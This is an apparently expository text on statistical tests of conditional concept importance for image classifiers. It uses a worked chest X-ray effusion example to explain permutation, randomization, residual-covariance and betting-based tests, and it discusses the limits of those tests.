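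Choosing a hypothesis also means choosing how finely to record each concept, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a classifier uses only the width of the heart, and flags 60% of moderately enlarged hearts and all very large ones. Each group has 200 patients, and 90 of the moderately enlarged group and 150 of the very large group have an effusion. Someone who recorded both groups as "enlarged" would find that the classifier flags 85% of patients with an effusion and 73% of those without. The gap exists only because patients with an effusion tend to have larger hearts. Comparing patients whose hearts have exactly the same width would remove it, but few patients would match. Blesch and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their method, where coarse groups can inflate the Type I error and very fine ones reduce power.

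Closely related concepts pose a similar trade-off. If S contains a near-copy of a concept, the concept hardly varies within a stratum, so we see the model's response over only a narrow range. König and colleagues argue that a smaller S can reveal more about the model's mechanism, which they consider valuable for safety. But their replacement values may then create combinations of features that never occur in reality.

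### When there is nothing left to compare

In the extreme case, conditioning on the whole representation H makes every concept irrelevant, because the prediction Ŷ = g(H) is then fixed. Conditioning on a long list of concepts can accidentally have the same effect. If H contains 1,024 numbers and each concept score is a weighted sum of them, 1,024 scores with linearly independent weights determine H exactly. Every further concept would then be conditionally unimportant for any classifier built on that representation. Teneggi and Sulam's lists of about 20 concepts are far too short for this to happen.

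Some concepts can't vary once the others are fixed, because the others determine them. Lists of X-ray labels often include "no finding", which is present exactly when every other finding is absent. Its value is known given the others, so it is conditionally unimportant even if the classifier responds to nothing else. Conditioning on "no finding" can also stop another concept from varying. If every finding except effusion is absent, "no finding" determines whether an effusion is present. An auditor should remove such a label from the list before testing.

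In other cases the missing combination is possible but absent from the data. If every enlarged heart in the hospital's archive came with an effusion, nobody could compare enlarged hearts with and without one. The formal definition from Boutilier and colleagues requires the probabilities to match only for combinations that can occur, so if a combination has probability zero, independence holds by default. Under this definition, "effusion makes no difference among enlarged hearts" would be true of that population, even though its data can't show whether effusion makes a difference.

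A useful comparison therefore needs *overlap*, meaning that a stratum contains images both with and without the concept. Overlap quickly becomes scarce as the set grows. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, fixing 19 of them creates 524,288 possible strata, more than twice the number of training images in CheXpert. Most strata would be empty, and many others would contain only one image.

Poor overlap affects what an overall result means even without empty strata. The covariance identity weights the gap in each stratum in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of images in the stratum that show the concept. A stratum in which 98% of images show an effusion therefore gets less than a tenth of the weight of an equally large one in which half do. If nearly all the patients with enlarged hearts had effusions, the average within-strata association would depend mostly on patients with normal hearts,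 although the radiologist asked about those with enlarged hearts.

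## How can a conditional hypothesis be tested?

If the hospital records heart size and effusion only as present or absent, it can investigate the radiologist's question by counting flags within each stratum. Graded findings and long lists of concepts need other methods, which rely on assumptions the data can't fully confirm.

### Counting flags within strata

Version 2, which responds to effusion only when the heart is enlarged, flags 320 of the 400 images with an enlarged heart. Of those 400 images, 240 also show an effusion. If effusion made no difference, we would expect 240 × 320/400 = 192 of them to be flagged. The actual number is 216, which is 24 more than expected.

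To see whether chance could produce this excess, imagine dealing out the 320 flags at random among the 400 images. The number that land on an image with an effusion would have a variance of

n₁n₀m₁m₀ / (N²(N − 1)),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of images with and without an effusion, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers with and without a flag, and N is the size of the stratum. Here the variance is 15.4 and the standard deviation is 3.92, so the excess is z = 24/3.92 ≈ 6.1 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, and a z beyond 6.1 about once in a billion times.

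The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is the usual choice for the stronger hypothesis that effusion makes no difference for either enlarged or normal hearts. It squares the total excess across the two strata and divides by the sum of the variances. Normal hearts contribute an excess of zero (6 flagged images with an effusion, as expected) and a variance of 4.9, so the statistic is 24²/(15.4 + 4.9) ≈ 28.4, above the 5% threshold of 3.84. For Version 1, which responds only to heart size, the statistic is zero.

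Opposite effects can cancel because the test adds the excesses before squaring them. For Version 3, the asymmetry detector, images with a left opacity get 125 fewer flags than expected when the right lung has an opacity, and 125 more when the right lung is clear. The statistic is therefore exactly zero, even though the left opacity decides every output within each stratum. Squaring each stratum's z before adding prevents this cancellation and gives 998 for Version 3. The threshold is then 5.99 for two strata and rises with each additional stratum.

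Whether the test detects an effect depends partly on the sample size. With a tenth of the images and the same proportions, there would be 40 enlarged hearts and z would fall to about 1.9, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. In repeated samples of this size, the test would detect Version 2's 25-point gap only about half the time.

### Shuffling within strata

The hospital can also run this test without the variance formula, by shuffling labels. It randomly reassigns the 240 "effusion present" labels among the 400 images of enlarged hearts, counts how many flagged images now carry the label, and repeats this thousands of times. The shuffled counts would average 192 and almost never reach the real count of 216. To test both strata together, the hospital shuffles the labels separately among enlarged and normal hearts.

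This permutation test also works for graded scores, with the difference in average score as the statistic. It is valid for any number of images because, under the null hypothesis, the real arrangement of labels within each stratum is as probable as any other.

Each label must stay within its stratum, because shuffling labels among all 1,000 images would test marginal independence instead. For Version 1, the real count of 198 flagged images with an effusion would then be about 12 standard deviations above the shuffled average of 114.

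A conditional hypothesis can in principle be tested when the conditioning set takes discrete values, such as "enlarged" and "normal". Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that some test for this case is valid at every sample size and detects any dependence given enough images. The number of images needed can be very large, because strata without overlap stay the same after any shuffle and so contribute nothing to the test.

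### Drawing substitute values

A familiar way to handle many concepts is to fit a regression that predicts the flags from all of them, then test whether effusion's coefficient is zero. This assumes the regression has the right form, which it would not for Version 3. Even when the form is right, the p-values can be wrong. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, simulated logistic regressions with 500 cases and 200 features. At the 5% level, the standard test rejected true null hypotheses 17% of the time in one setting and 19% in another.

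Their alternative, the conditional randomization test, makes no assumption about how the prediction depends on the concepts. It does require a conditional sampler, a model that draws plausible values of one concept given the others. For effusion, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how closely the predictions go with effusion, and compute it from the real data.
2. For each image, draw a substitute effusion value from the distribution of effusion given that image's other concepts. The draw must not use the prediction.
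3. Recompute T with the substitute values, leaving the predictions and all other concepts as they were.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times. The p-value is (1 + the number of substitute statistics at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1).

If K is 999 and 11 of the substitute statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 12/1,000 = 0.012. The test changes only one column in a table of concept scores, so it doesn't require editing images or rerunning the classifier.

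The test works because, under the null hypothesis, the prediction gives no information about effusion beyond what the other concepts give. The real effusion values are then one more draw from the distribution that produced the substitutes, so the real statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 statistics. This holds for any number of images and any statistic.

The choice of statistic affects the test's power. Suppose we test Version 2 on enlarged hearts with a sampler that correctly gives each of them an effusion with probability 60%. If T is the number of flagged images with an effusion, the real value of 216 is only 2.7 standard deviations above the average for the substitutes, because the total number of effusions also varies from draw to draw. If T is the difference in flag rates, the real value is 6.1 standard deviations above the average.

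Computing time can be a serious constraint. For an audit of 20 concepts, the corrected threshold of 0.0025 requires at least 399 substitutes per concept, or about 8,000 computations of T, which is manageable if T is simple. Candès and colleagues report roughly three years of serial computing time for a simulation with 400 cases and 600 features, where each T required fitting a regression. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) describes a variant that draws one substitute for each case and then randomly swaps real and substitute values. If the sampler is exactly right, the variant's power tends to one as the sample grows.

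### Correlating what is left over

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a test that needs two ordinary predictions in place of a sampler. One regression predicts the classifier's score from the conditioning concepts, and another predicts effusion from the same concepts. What each regression fails to predict is its residual. For image i, the product of the two residuals is

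R_i = (ŷ_i − predicted ŷ_i) × (z_ij − predicted z_ij).

If effusion makes no difference once the conditioning concepts are fixed, these products should average about zero. The generalised covariance measure (GCM) is their average divided by its standard error,

T = √n × mean(R) / sd(R),

which approximately follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis if the regressions are good enough.

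In Version 2, the predicted flag rates are 80% for enlarged hearts and 10% for normal ones, and the predicted effusion rates are 60% and 10%. A flagged image with an enlarged heart and an effusion has residuals of 0.2 and 0.4, whose product is 0.08. Over all 1,000 images, the products add up to 24, the same excess as before. T is about 5.1, close to 5.3, the square root of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic. So for present/absent findings, the GCM is nearly the same test as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel, but it also works when heart width and effusion size are continuous.

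It too misses Version 3, giving exactly zero because it averages over the whole population. It can also miss a dependence that doesn't cancel between strata, because graded quantities can be dependent and still have zero covariance. *Algorithm-agnostic significance testing in supervised learning with multimodal data* (Kook and Lundborg, 2024) gives an example in which the outcome depends on the square of a normally distributed feature. Large positive and large negative values then raise the outcome equally, so the average product is zero. The test could similarly miss a classifier's dependence on lung inflation if its score rose for both over-inflated and under-inflated lungs.

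Testing the residuals for any dependence, rather than only for covariance, can produce false positives. Shah and Peters show this with two quantities, each of which is Z multiplied by a separate random number. The quantities are independent given Z, so the null hypothesis is true. Neither can be predicted from Z, so the residuals are the quantities themselves. Both residuals tend to be larger when Z is larger, so their sizes are related even though the quantities are independent given Z.

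A safer remedy is to weight the products differently in different parts of the population. With weights of +1 where the right lung is clear and −1 where it has an opacity, the two halves of Version 3 would reinforce each other. Kook and Lundborg also describe the projected covariance measure (PCM), which uses the data to choose what to test for. On half of the data, it estimates how much knowing the concept changes the predicted outcome once the conditioning set is known. On the other half, it tests whether this estimated change correlates with the outcome's residual. The PCM doesn't require predicting the concept itself, so the concept could even be a whole image. But splitting the data reduces power. It also makes the p-value depend on the particular split, so Kook and Lundborg average the statistic over 5 to 10 splits.

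### Why no test works for all continuous data

All of these methods for continuous data require something beyond the data, such as a correct sampler or accurate regressions, and no better test can remove that requirement. Shah and Peters prove that if a test's Type I error is at most α for every conditionally independent distribution of continuous data, its power is at most α against every dependent one, however many images are used. A valid 5% test would therefore detect dependence no more often than a test that ignored the images and rejected the null hypothesis at random 5% of the time.

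*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difficulty. C is a continuous quantity, and A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus their own noise. A and B are independent given C, because that digit is all they share. But A and B seem strongly related and C seems irrelevant, so nobody would discover the independence without knowing which digit to look at.

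The proof uses the same trick to turn dependence into independence. Suppose a classifier's score really does depend on the size of the effusion among patients with the same heart width. Round the size of each effusion, and write its digits at the far end of the decimal expansion of that patient's heart width. The new widths are almost identical to the old ones, but they now determine the rounded size of the effusion, which therefore adds no information once the width is fixed. A test that rejected the null hypothesis for the original data will almost always reject it for the altered data as well, and there the rejection is a Type I error. (The full proof adds a little noise, and hides the digits in many different ways to defeat tests that look for them.)

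The theorem requires only the conditioning variable to be continuous. If heart size is recorded as "enlarged" or "normal", the theorem does not apply and the permutation test is valid. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a width in millimetres either, since the width has a limited number of possible values. In practice this helps little, because few patients would share the same width.

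The theorem concerns tests that keep their Type I error below α for all null distributions at once. Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee. For each null distribution the error eventually falls to α, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. For years it was unclear whether a test with this weaker guarantee could eventually detect every dependence. Sutherland shows that none can, and identifies errors in two earlier papers whose results implied otherwise. For any such test and any limit above α, there is some dependence for which the test's eventual power stays below that limit. This restriction is still milder than Shah and Peters's, because Sutherland also constructs a test whose eventual power exceeds α for every dependence and reaches one for any dependence above a threshold that the user sets.

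The theorem rules out a test that an auditor could use without knowing anything about the data, but a hospital's tests may still work. Heart widths don't contain effusion sizes in their far decimal places, and He and colleagues doubt that such an artificial case explains why tests so often go wrong in practice. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists several assumptions that researchers make in response to the theorem, including that the distribution of the concept given the others is well estimated, and that this distribution is smooth, meaning it changes only gradually with the conditioning variable. The paper itself studies a monotone relation, such as larger hearts tending to occur with larger effusions.

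### When the assumption fails

The conditional randomization test is reliable only if its sampler is accurate. Suppose that 60% of enlarged hearts in the population have an effusion, but the hospital's sampler uses 55%. Version 1 flags 320 of the 400 enlarged hearts without regard to effusion. About 192 of the flagged images will really have an effusion, compared with an average of about 176 in the substitutes. If T is the number of flagged images with an effusion, a 5% test would reject the true null hypothesis more than half the time. With ten times as many images, it would almost always reject it, because a larger sample reduces the chance variation but not the sampler's error.

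In this example, the difference in flag rates would not have misled, because it averages zero for Version 1 whatever share of effusions the sampler uses. But it too would mislead if effusions and flags both became more common as heart width increased and the sampler conditioned only on whether the heart was enlarged.

*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) bounds the Type I error when the sampler is inaccurate. The error is at most α plus the total variation distance between the true distribution and the sampler's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The distance is measured over all the images together, so small errors accumulate. In the example, it is 0.05 for one enlarged heart but about 0.69 for 400, which guarantees only that the Type I error is below 74%.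 The same bound covers the paper's own test, which rearranges the recorded values of the concept instead of drawing new ones. Among the enlarged hearts, this test would always keep exactly 240 effusions, so the mistaken 55% would not raise its Type I error.

Fitting the sampler requires concept scores but not diagnoses, so the hospital can use any X-rays that have such scores. A larger archive doesn't correct mistakes in the scores themselves, though. Some evidence suggests that moderate errors in the sampler can be harmless. Candès and colleagues tested knockoffs, a related method that creates one artificial copy of every feature, using an estimate of the features' covariances that was off by nearly 50%. Power and the share of false discoveries were almost the same as with the true covariances. But the features were normally distributed and the method was different, so this is weak reassurance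 about findings on X-rays.

The GCM needs accurate regressions instead, but only the product of their errors matters. Suppose both regressions are off by 0.1 for every image in the Version 1 example, always in the same direction as each other. The average product of residuals is then 0.01 when it should be zero, which is about 2.2 standard errors with 1,000 images. A 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about 60% of the time. If both errors were half as large, the bias would be a quarter as large and the test would reject about 9% of the time. Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, which many regression methods achieve when the true relationships are reasonably smooth.

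He and colleagues find the same cause of false positives in kernel tests, which compare the residuals of many transformations of the variables at once. They can build a kernel test that is valid at every sample size and eventually detects any dependence if they know the exact averages that the regressions estimate. But when those averages are estimated, the estimation errors look like dependence. Tuning the test to focus more closely on particular values of the conditioning variable increased its power but also tended to produce more false positives.

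Permutation tests can also handle a continuous conditioning variable, such as heart width, by shuffling a concept among patients with similar values of that variable. They then assume that the rates of effusions and flags vary smoothly with heart width, because both can become more common as it increases, even within a group.

### How recent tests compare

*Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (Fröhlich, Kostić et al., 2026) proposes SpectralCIT, a test meant to avoid both the sampler and the full regressions. It trains neural networks on part of the data to find the few features of X, Y and Z that best capture the dependence that remains between X and Y given Z. On the rest of the data, it measures how strongly the features of X and Y vary together, subtracts the part that runs through the features of Z, and compares the result with a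 chi-squared distribution. The test still depends on how well the networks are trained. If the features of Z missed something that influences both X and Y, its effect would be wrongly counted as conditional dependence.

In one of their simulations, X and Y are nonlinear functions of the average of 50 to 300 conditioning variables plus noise, and under the alternative hypothesis they also share an extra source of noise. Each setting had 100 runs of 1,000 cases. Two kernel tests and GCIT, a randomization test that uses a neural network as its sampler, had high power but rejected true null hypotheses too often. DGCIT, which trains two such networks, completely failed to control these Type I errors. SpectralCIT and NNLSCIT, which shuffles among similar cases, controlled them and still had high power.

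In a second simulation, with 100 conditioning variables and relationships that oscillate rapidly near zero, NNLSCIT failed but SpectralCIT did not. The rapid oscillation violates NNLSCIT's smoothness assumption. In a third simulation, the GCM controlled its Type I error but had very little power. Each setting was run only 100 times, so an estimated error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the simulations can reveal a large excess of errors but not a slight one. Fröhlich and colleagues also acknowledge that SpectralCIT tends to reject too rarely, which reduces its power, and that the field has no standard way of choosing each test's settings.

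The tests can also disagree on real data. Kook and Lundborg compared them on 472 cancer cell lines, asking whether the response to a drug depends on a mutation given 465 other mutations. For six of the ten mutations they report, every test gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. The table shows the other four.

| Mutation | GCIT | DGCIT | GCM | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLT3 | 0.521 | <0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
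| PRKD1 | 0.002 | <0.001 | 0.165 | 0.011 |
| PIP5K1A | 0.001 | <0.001 | 0.464 | 0.022 |
| MAP3K5 | <0.001 | 0.794 | 0.504 | 0.022 |

GCIT and DGCIT both use learned samplers but give opposite answers for FLT3 and MAP3K5. Nobody knows the right answers, so the table can't show which test is wrong.

These p-values are also flawed because earlier researchers had used the same cell lines to discard mutations with little marginal correlation with the drug response. When Kook and Lundborg started from all 1,638 mutations instead, the PCM gave a p-value below 0.05 for only two of the ten, both in BRAF, the gene whose protein the drug was designed to block. An auditor who uses the same X-rays to pick concepts that look important marginally and then to test them conditionally risks getting similarly flawed p-values.

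Fröhlich and colleagues used three tests to check whether three gene-activity scores carry information about breast cancer survival beyond what a microscope image of the tumour shows. The outcome here is the patient's survival rather than a classifier's prediction. One test, SpectralCIT, gave a p-value below 0.001, and the other two gave 0.068 and 0.38. They take this as a sign that SpectralCIT detects a complex dependence that the others miss. They also found that adding the gene scores to the image features raised a prediction model's accuracy from 91% to 95%.

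However, the 1,341 cases are patches from only 135 slides, with up to ten per slide, and patches from one patient share the same survival outcome. All three tests assume independent cases, so a p-value based on 1,341 of them probably overstates the evidence. Having several patches per patient could also explain the gain in accuracy. If patches from one patient were in both the training and the test data, the gene scores could have helped the model recognise the patient. A hospital with several X-rays of each patient would face the same problem, and could avoid most of it by using one image per patient.

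## Can the question be answered for one patient's image?

The tests described so far compare many patients, so their results describe a population. A radiologist looking at one X-ray may want to know whether the effusion matters to the classifier, given that the heart is enlarged. One image gives only one prediction, which isn't enough to estimate a distribution. Teneggi and Sulam therefore run the classifier on other images that share chosen findings with hers. Their tests use betting instead of p-values, both for one image and for a population.

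### Testing by betting

A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in rounds. Before each round she chooses a stake v, the fraction of her wealth to risk. The round then produces a payoff κ between −1 and 1, and her wealth becomes

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + v_t κ_t).

The bettor rejects the null hypothesis when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. With a stake of 0.5 and a steady payoff of 0.5, each round multiplies her wealth by 1.25, and she passes 20 in round 14. With a steady payoff of 0.1, each round multiplies her wealth by only 1.05, so she needs 62 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam therefore rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects.

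The game must be fair, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, the payoff averages zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. No choice of stakes can then raise her expected wealth above 1. Suppose she stops as soon as she reaches 20, and the probability of ever getting there is p. Her wealth is never negative, so her expected wealth is at least 20p. Therefore 20p ≤ 1, and p is at most 5%. This result, Ville's inequality, bounds the Type I error over all rounds together, so the hospital can check its results after every patient and stop whenever it likes. Doing that with an ordinary p-value would raise the Type I error, because every check is another chance of a false alarm.

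Suppose a bettor plays a game on our hospital's patients with enlarged hearts, 60% of whom have an effusion. For each patient, she draws a substitute effusion value that is "present" with probability 60%. A value agrees with the prediction if it is "present" and the classifier flags the image, or if it is "absent" and the classifier doesn't. The payoff is 1 if only the real value agrees, −1 if only the substitute agrees, and 0 otherwise. For Version 1, which responds only to heart size, she wins 24% of rounds and loses 24%. For Version 2, which flags 90% of enlarged hearts with an effusion and 65% of those without, she wins 30% and loses 18%. If she stakes a quarter of her current money on each round, she would typically have 20 times her starting amount after about 200 patients.

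With a stake of 0.5, her wealth would tend to shrink even though the odds favour her, because a loss halves it and a win adds only half. Teneggi and Sulam adjust the stake after each round using earlier payoffs. The test stays valid under any such rule, as long as the stake is set before the payoff is known.

Being able to stop at any time makes the betting test somewhat less powerful. Counting flags among about 85 patients with enlarged hearts would detect Version 2's gap four times out of five. Much of the difference comes from the randomness of drawing a single substitute. If the payoff were averaged over both possible substitute values, the betting test would need about 100 patients instead of 200.

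### Real values against substitutes

Teneggi and Sulam's test for a population, c-SKIT, checks whether the prediction depends on a concept given all the others on the list. Each round takes one new image, draws a substitute value for the concept from a conditional sampler, and compares the record containing the real value with the same record containing the substitute. The conditional randomization test makes the same swap but typically resamples the whole dataset hundreds of times. c-SKIT draws one substitute per image and stops once it rejects the null hypothesis.

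To make money, the bettor needs a score that tends to be higher for real records. Teneggi and Sulam build one with a kernel, a function that gives a large number for two similar records and a small number for dissimilar ones. The score ρ of a record is its average similarity to the earlier real records minus its average similarity to the earlier records with substitutes. The payoff is

κ = tanh(ρ(real) − ρ(substitute)),

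where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the two records are interchangeable, so each positive payoff is exactly as likely as the corresponding negative one and the game is fair. A poor score doesn't make the test invalid, but the bettor will rarely get rich with it.

Their sampler weights each training image by how closely its other concept scores match those of the current image. It picks one image at random according to these weights and uses that image's score on the tested concept, plus a little noise. They tune the weights so that effectively 2,000 images contribute to each draw, which is about a fifth of the data in one of their training sets (9,469 images). This holds the other concepts only loosely fixed. As more images contribute, the substitute scores come closer to draws from the whole population, and a redundant concept could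 then look important.

### Matching one patient

For a single image, x-SKIT tests the local hypothesis for a concept j, given a set S of fixed concepts. Each round draws one representation from images matched to the patient's on S and j, and another from images matched only on S. The second stage of the classifier, g, turns both into predictions, and a kernel score like the one above gives the payoff. This avoids generating artificial X-rays, because g works directly on representations.

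The radiologist's question corresponds to S = {enlarged heart} and j = effusion. If her patient has both findings, each round compares an X-ray that shows both with one that shows an enlarged heart, with or without an effusion. Version 2 flags 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second. If the payoff is 1 when Version 2 flags only the first X-ray and −1 when it flags only the second, the bettor wins 18% of rounds and loses 8%. With the best stake, the bettor typically reaches 20 after about 150 rounds.

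For a patient with an enlarged heart and no effusion, the rates are 65% and 80%. A bettor betting in the other direction needs only about 107 rounds, so the absence of an effusion would rank as more important for this patient than the presence of one does for the other patient.

The Type I guarantee assumes draws from the true distribution. The rounds here are draws from an archive, so the guarantee is weaker, because a small archive only roughly matches that distribution. Suppose the hospital had only 40 X-rays with enlarged hearts, and Version 1 happened to flag 20 of the 24 with an effusion and 12 of the 16 without. The flag rate would be 83% for those with an effusion and 80% for all 40. That difference is due to chance, but if the bettor kept drawing from the same 40 images, she would eventually reject. Limiting the number of rounds reduces the problem, and Teneggi and Sulam stopped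 after at most 200 in their tests on photographs.

Matching is also harder for graded concepts. Their procedure draws a complete list of concept scores that is plausible given the fixed ones, then finds the real image with the closest scores. Every representation therefore comes from a real image, but that image may not match the patient's exactly, even on the concepts in S.

### When there are twenty concepts

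If the hospital tested 20 unimportant concepts and rejected each null hypothesis at a wealth of 20, it could expect up to one false alarm. Teneggi and Sulam instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the concepts that a test calls important. With m concepts, the s-th one to be accepted as important must reach a wealth of

m / (α × s).

For 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first concept must reach 400, the second 200 and the third about 133. The first threshold is as strict as requiring a p-value of 0.0025. With a stake of 0.5 and a steady payoff of 0.5, the first concept would need 27 rounds instead of 14. The theorem behind this, by Wang and Ramdas, holds however the concepts' results depend on each other, which is useful in radiology because findings tend to occur together.

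### Simulated data and coloured digits

Teneggi and Sulam first tried the tests on simulated data, where they knew the right answers and could use an exact sampler. Three concepts Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ followed normal distributions, with Z₃ centred on the value of Z₁. The output was an S-shaped function of

β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂Z₃ + β₃Z₃,

plus a little noise. When β₁ is zero, Z₁ is irrelevant given the other two, even though it is correlated with Z₃. They ran each test 100 times on up to 1,000 cases. With a common bell-shaped kernel, c-SKIT kept its Type I error under control when β₁ was zero, and it rejected sooner as β₁ increased. With a linear kernel it never rejected at all, because a linear kernel cannot tell certain different distributions apart. An auditor who chose that kernel might conclude that nothing mattered.

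The same data provided a local test. Because Z₂ enters only through the product Z₂Z₃, its value does not matter when Z₃ is zero. x-SKIT controlled its Type I error when Z₃ was fixed at zero, and it rejected faster when Z₃ was fixed further from zero in either direction.

The second experiment used a neural network trained on 50,000 images to count coloured handwritten digits in a grid, which it did with over 99% accuracy. The researchers made some counts depend on others. Images with more blue zeros tended to have more green fives, and the number of red threes was usually the higher of two possible values when the number of orange threes times the number of green fives was at least three. Blue zeros were therefore related to red threes only through green fives.

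The network's predicted number of red threes followed this pattern. With the bell-shaped kernel, c-SKIT controlled its Type I error for blue zeros given the other digits. But with only 100 images, it ranked blue twos, which were unrelated to red threes, above green fives. For single images, x-SKIT held the number of orange threes fixed and tested green fives, with up to 400 draws. The test nearly always rejected when the image contained an orange three. When the image contained none, the product was zero regardless of the number of green fives, and the test rejected no more often than it should.

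Teneggi and Sulam compared these results with those of Grad-CAM, a common method for making saliency maps. Its maps highlighted only the red threes, so they would not show a user that the prediction varied with the green fives. They count this against saliency maps. However, a network that counts red threes almost perfectly would gain little from using the green fives, and the association probably comes from the way the images were made. The saliency map may well be the better guide to what the network does, while x-SKIT measures which features occur together in the data.

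### Photographs of animals and birds

The experiments with real photographs used eight vision-language models, which learn to match images with text. The models classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of a tiger". All eight models are from 2024 or earlier and none of the photographs is medical, so the results are only weak evidence about chest X-rays.

The first dataset, AwA2, has 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species. For each of the ten species that the models classified best, Teneggi and Sulam tested 20 attributes, such as "stripes" or "hooves", of which ten were common in the species and ten were absent. Most attributes were marginally important, but c-SKIT rejected less often and took longer. Redundancy is a more likely reason for this than the one Teneggi and Sulam give, since "hooves" adds little once "grazer" and "long legs" are known. They say that conditional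 independence is the stronger condition, but it is not stronger in general.

They also checked the ten top-ranked attributes for each species against the annotations, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The marginal test scored 0.65, c-SKIT scored 0.57, and the linear formula of a post-hoc concept bottleneck model scored 0.53. Picking ten of the 20 attributes at random would score 0.5 on average, so c-SKIT did little better than chance. That doesn't necessarily mean c-SKIT was wrong. The annotations are a poor measure of conditional importance, because an attribute can be present but redundant, and an absent one can matter by lowering a score.

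Another check is to compare the rankings between models. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average agreement between two models was 0.50 for the marginal test, 0.46 for c-SKIT and 0.36 for the bottleneck models. Different models may rely on similar concepts, but the agreement could also arise because all eight were given images of the same animals, with the same attributes occurring together.

The second dataset, CUB, provided the main test of x-SKIT on real images. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of birds, annotated with details such as bill colour. For each of 100 photographs, Teneggi and Sulam tested seven attributes that were present and typical of the species, and seven that were absent. They used the human annotations as concept scores and drew samples from photographs with matching annotations. They conditioned on one, two or four other attributes chosen at random, and averaged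 the results over 100 such choices.

| Attributes held fixed | Agreement between rankings | Agreement on which attributes matter | F1 against annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The F1 scores are much higher than for the animals, but the choice of attributes made the task easier. Suppose 5% of birds have an orange bill, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest, or 14% overall. An orange bill raises the rate by 76 points, while its absence lowers it by only 4. The local test compares each bird with the average, so a rare attribute will look unimportant almost automatically when it is absent. The same would happen with rare findings on X-rays. F1 fell when four attributes were fixed, as Teneggi and Sulam expected, because each attribute adds less when more are already known.

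Agreement was lower on Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs in ten easily separated classes. It has no concept annotations, so the concept scores had to come from the models, and the sampler had to estimate which concepts occur together. With one concept fixed, agreement between rankings fell to 0.59, and agreement on which concepts mattered fell to 0.71. In the same experiment, "fishing" was important for a photograph of an English springer in water, although it need not be important for springers in general.

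### What a Shapley value tests

Many users of explanation software already have a number, called a Shapley value, for each feature of one case. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) shows how these values relate to conditional tests. Its features are parts of the input, such as regions of an image, and x-SKIT later applied the same kind of hypothesis to concepts.

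The Shapley value of feature j is a weighted average over every set C of other features:

φ_j = Σ_C w_C × γ_C, where γ_C = E[f(X with C and j fixed)] − E[f(X with C fixed)].

A fixed feature keeps the value it has in this case, and the remaining features take random values that are plausible given the fixed ones. Each γ_C is the average change in the prediction from fixing j when C is already fixed. The corresponding test has the null hypothesis that fixing j does not change the distribution of predictions. An earlier test by Burns, Thomason and Tansey always held all the other features fixed, whereas here C can be any set.

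Suppose heart size and effusion are the only two features, and use Version 2's flag rates as its scores. For a patient with both findings, the average score is 38% with nothing fixed, 74% with the effusion fixed, 80% with the enlarged heart fixed and 90% with both fixed. Fixing the effusion adds 36 points when nothing else is fixed and 10 points when the enlarged heart is already fixed. The effusion's Shapley value is the average of the two, 23 points. The radiologist asked only about the 10-point increase, which she couldn't recover from the Shapley value alone.

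Teneggi and colleagues prove that with many random draws, the expected p-value of each test is at most 1 − γ_C. An increase γ_C of more than 0.95 therefore guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05. For the effusion's 10-point increase, the bound is 0.90, which is too high to be useful. If γ_C is below about −0.22, the expected p-value must be above 0.05, because the test detects only increases. Values between these two thresholds are uninformative, and they probably include most of the values that users see. To expect to reject the hypothesis that the feature is irrelevant for every set C, we would need a whole Shapley value of at least 0.975. These limits apply to inferring a p-value from a Shapley value, and running the test itself can detect much smaller effects.

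They illustrate this with a network that detects infected cells in images of human blood smears, treating each of an image's four quadrants as a feature. In one image, only the upper right quadrant had an infected cell. Its Shapley value was close to 1, and all eight of its tests had p-values near zero. In another image, two quadrants had infected cells, and each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. The tests for one of these quadrants rejected the null hypothesis only when the other was not already fixed, because one infected cell is enough for a positive result. A value of 0.5 was too small to reject the overall hypothesis that the quadrant was irrelevant, although that hypothesis was clearly false.

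That experiment replaced the hidden quadrants with the average of the training images, as a lot of explanation software does, instead of using a conditional sampler. The average doesn't depend on what the visible quadrants show, so the p-values don't strictly test the conditional hypothesis.

### When the sampler is only an estimate

An inaccurate sampler makes a betting game unfair. With the earlier faulty sampler, which gives enlarged hearts an effusion 55% of the time instead of 60%, the bettor in the first game above would win 26% of rounds against Version 1 and lose 23%. A bettor who found the right small stake would typically reach 20 after a little more than 3,000 patients, even though effusion makes no difference to Version 1. If the test is open-ended, the hospital can keep adding patients until that happens.

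He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, point out that existing sequential tests typically require the exact conditional distribution and are fragile when it must be estimated. Their alternative bets on a different kernel statistic and recalibrates the payoffs. It produced far fewer excess Type I errors on simulated data and fairness tasks while keeping power high.

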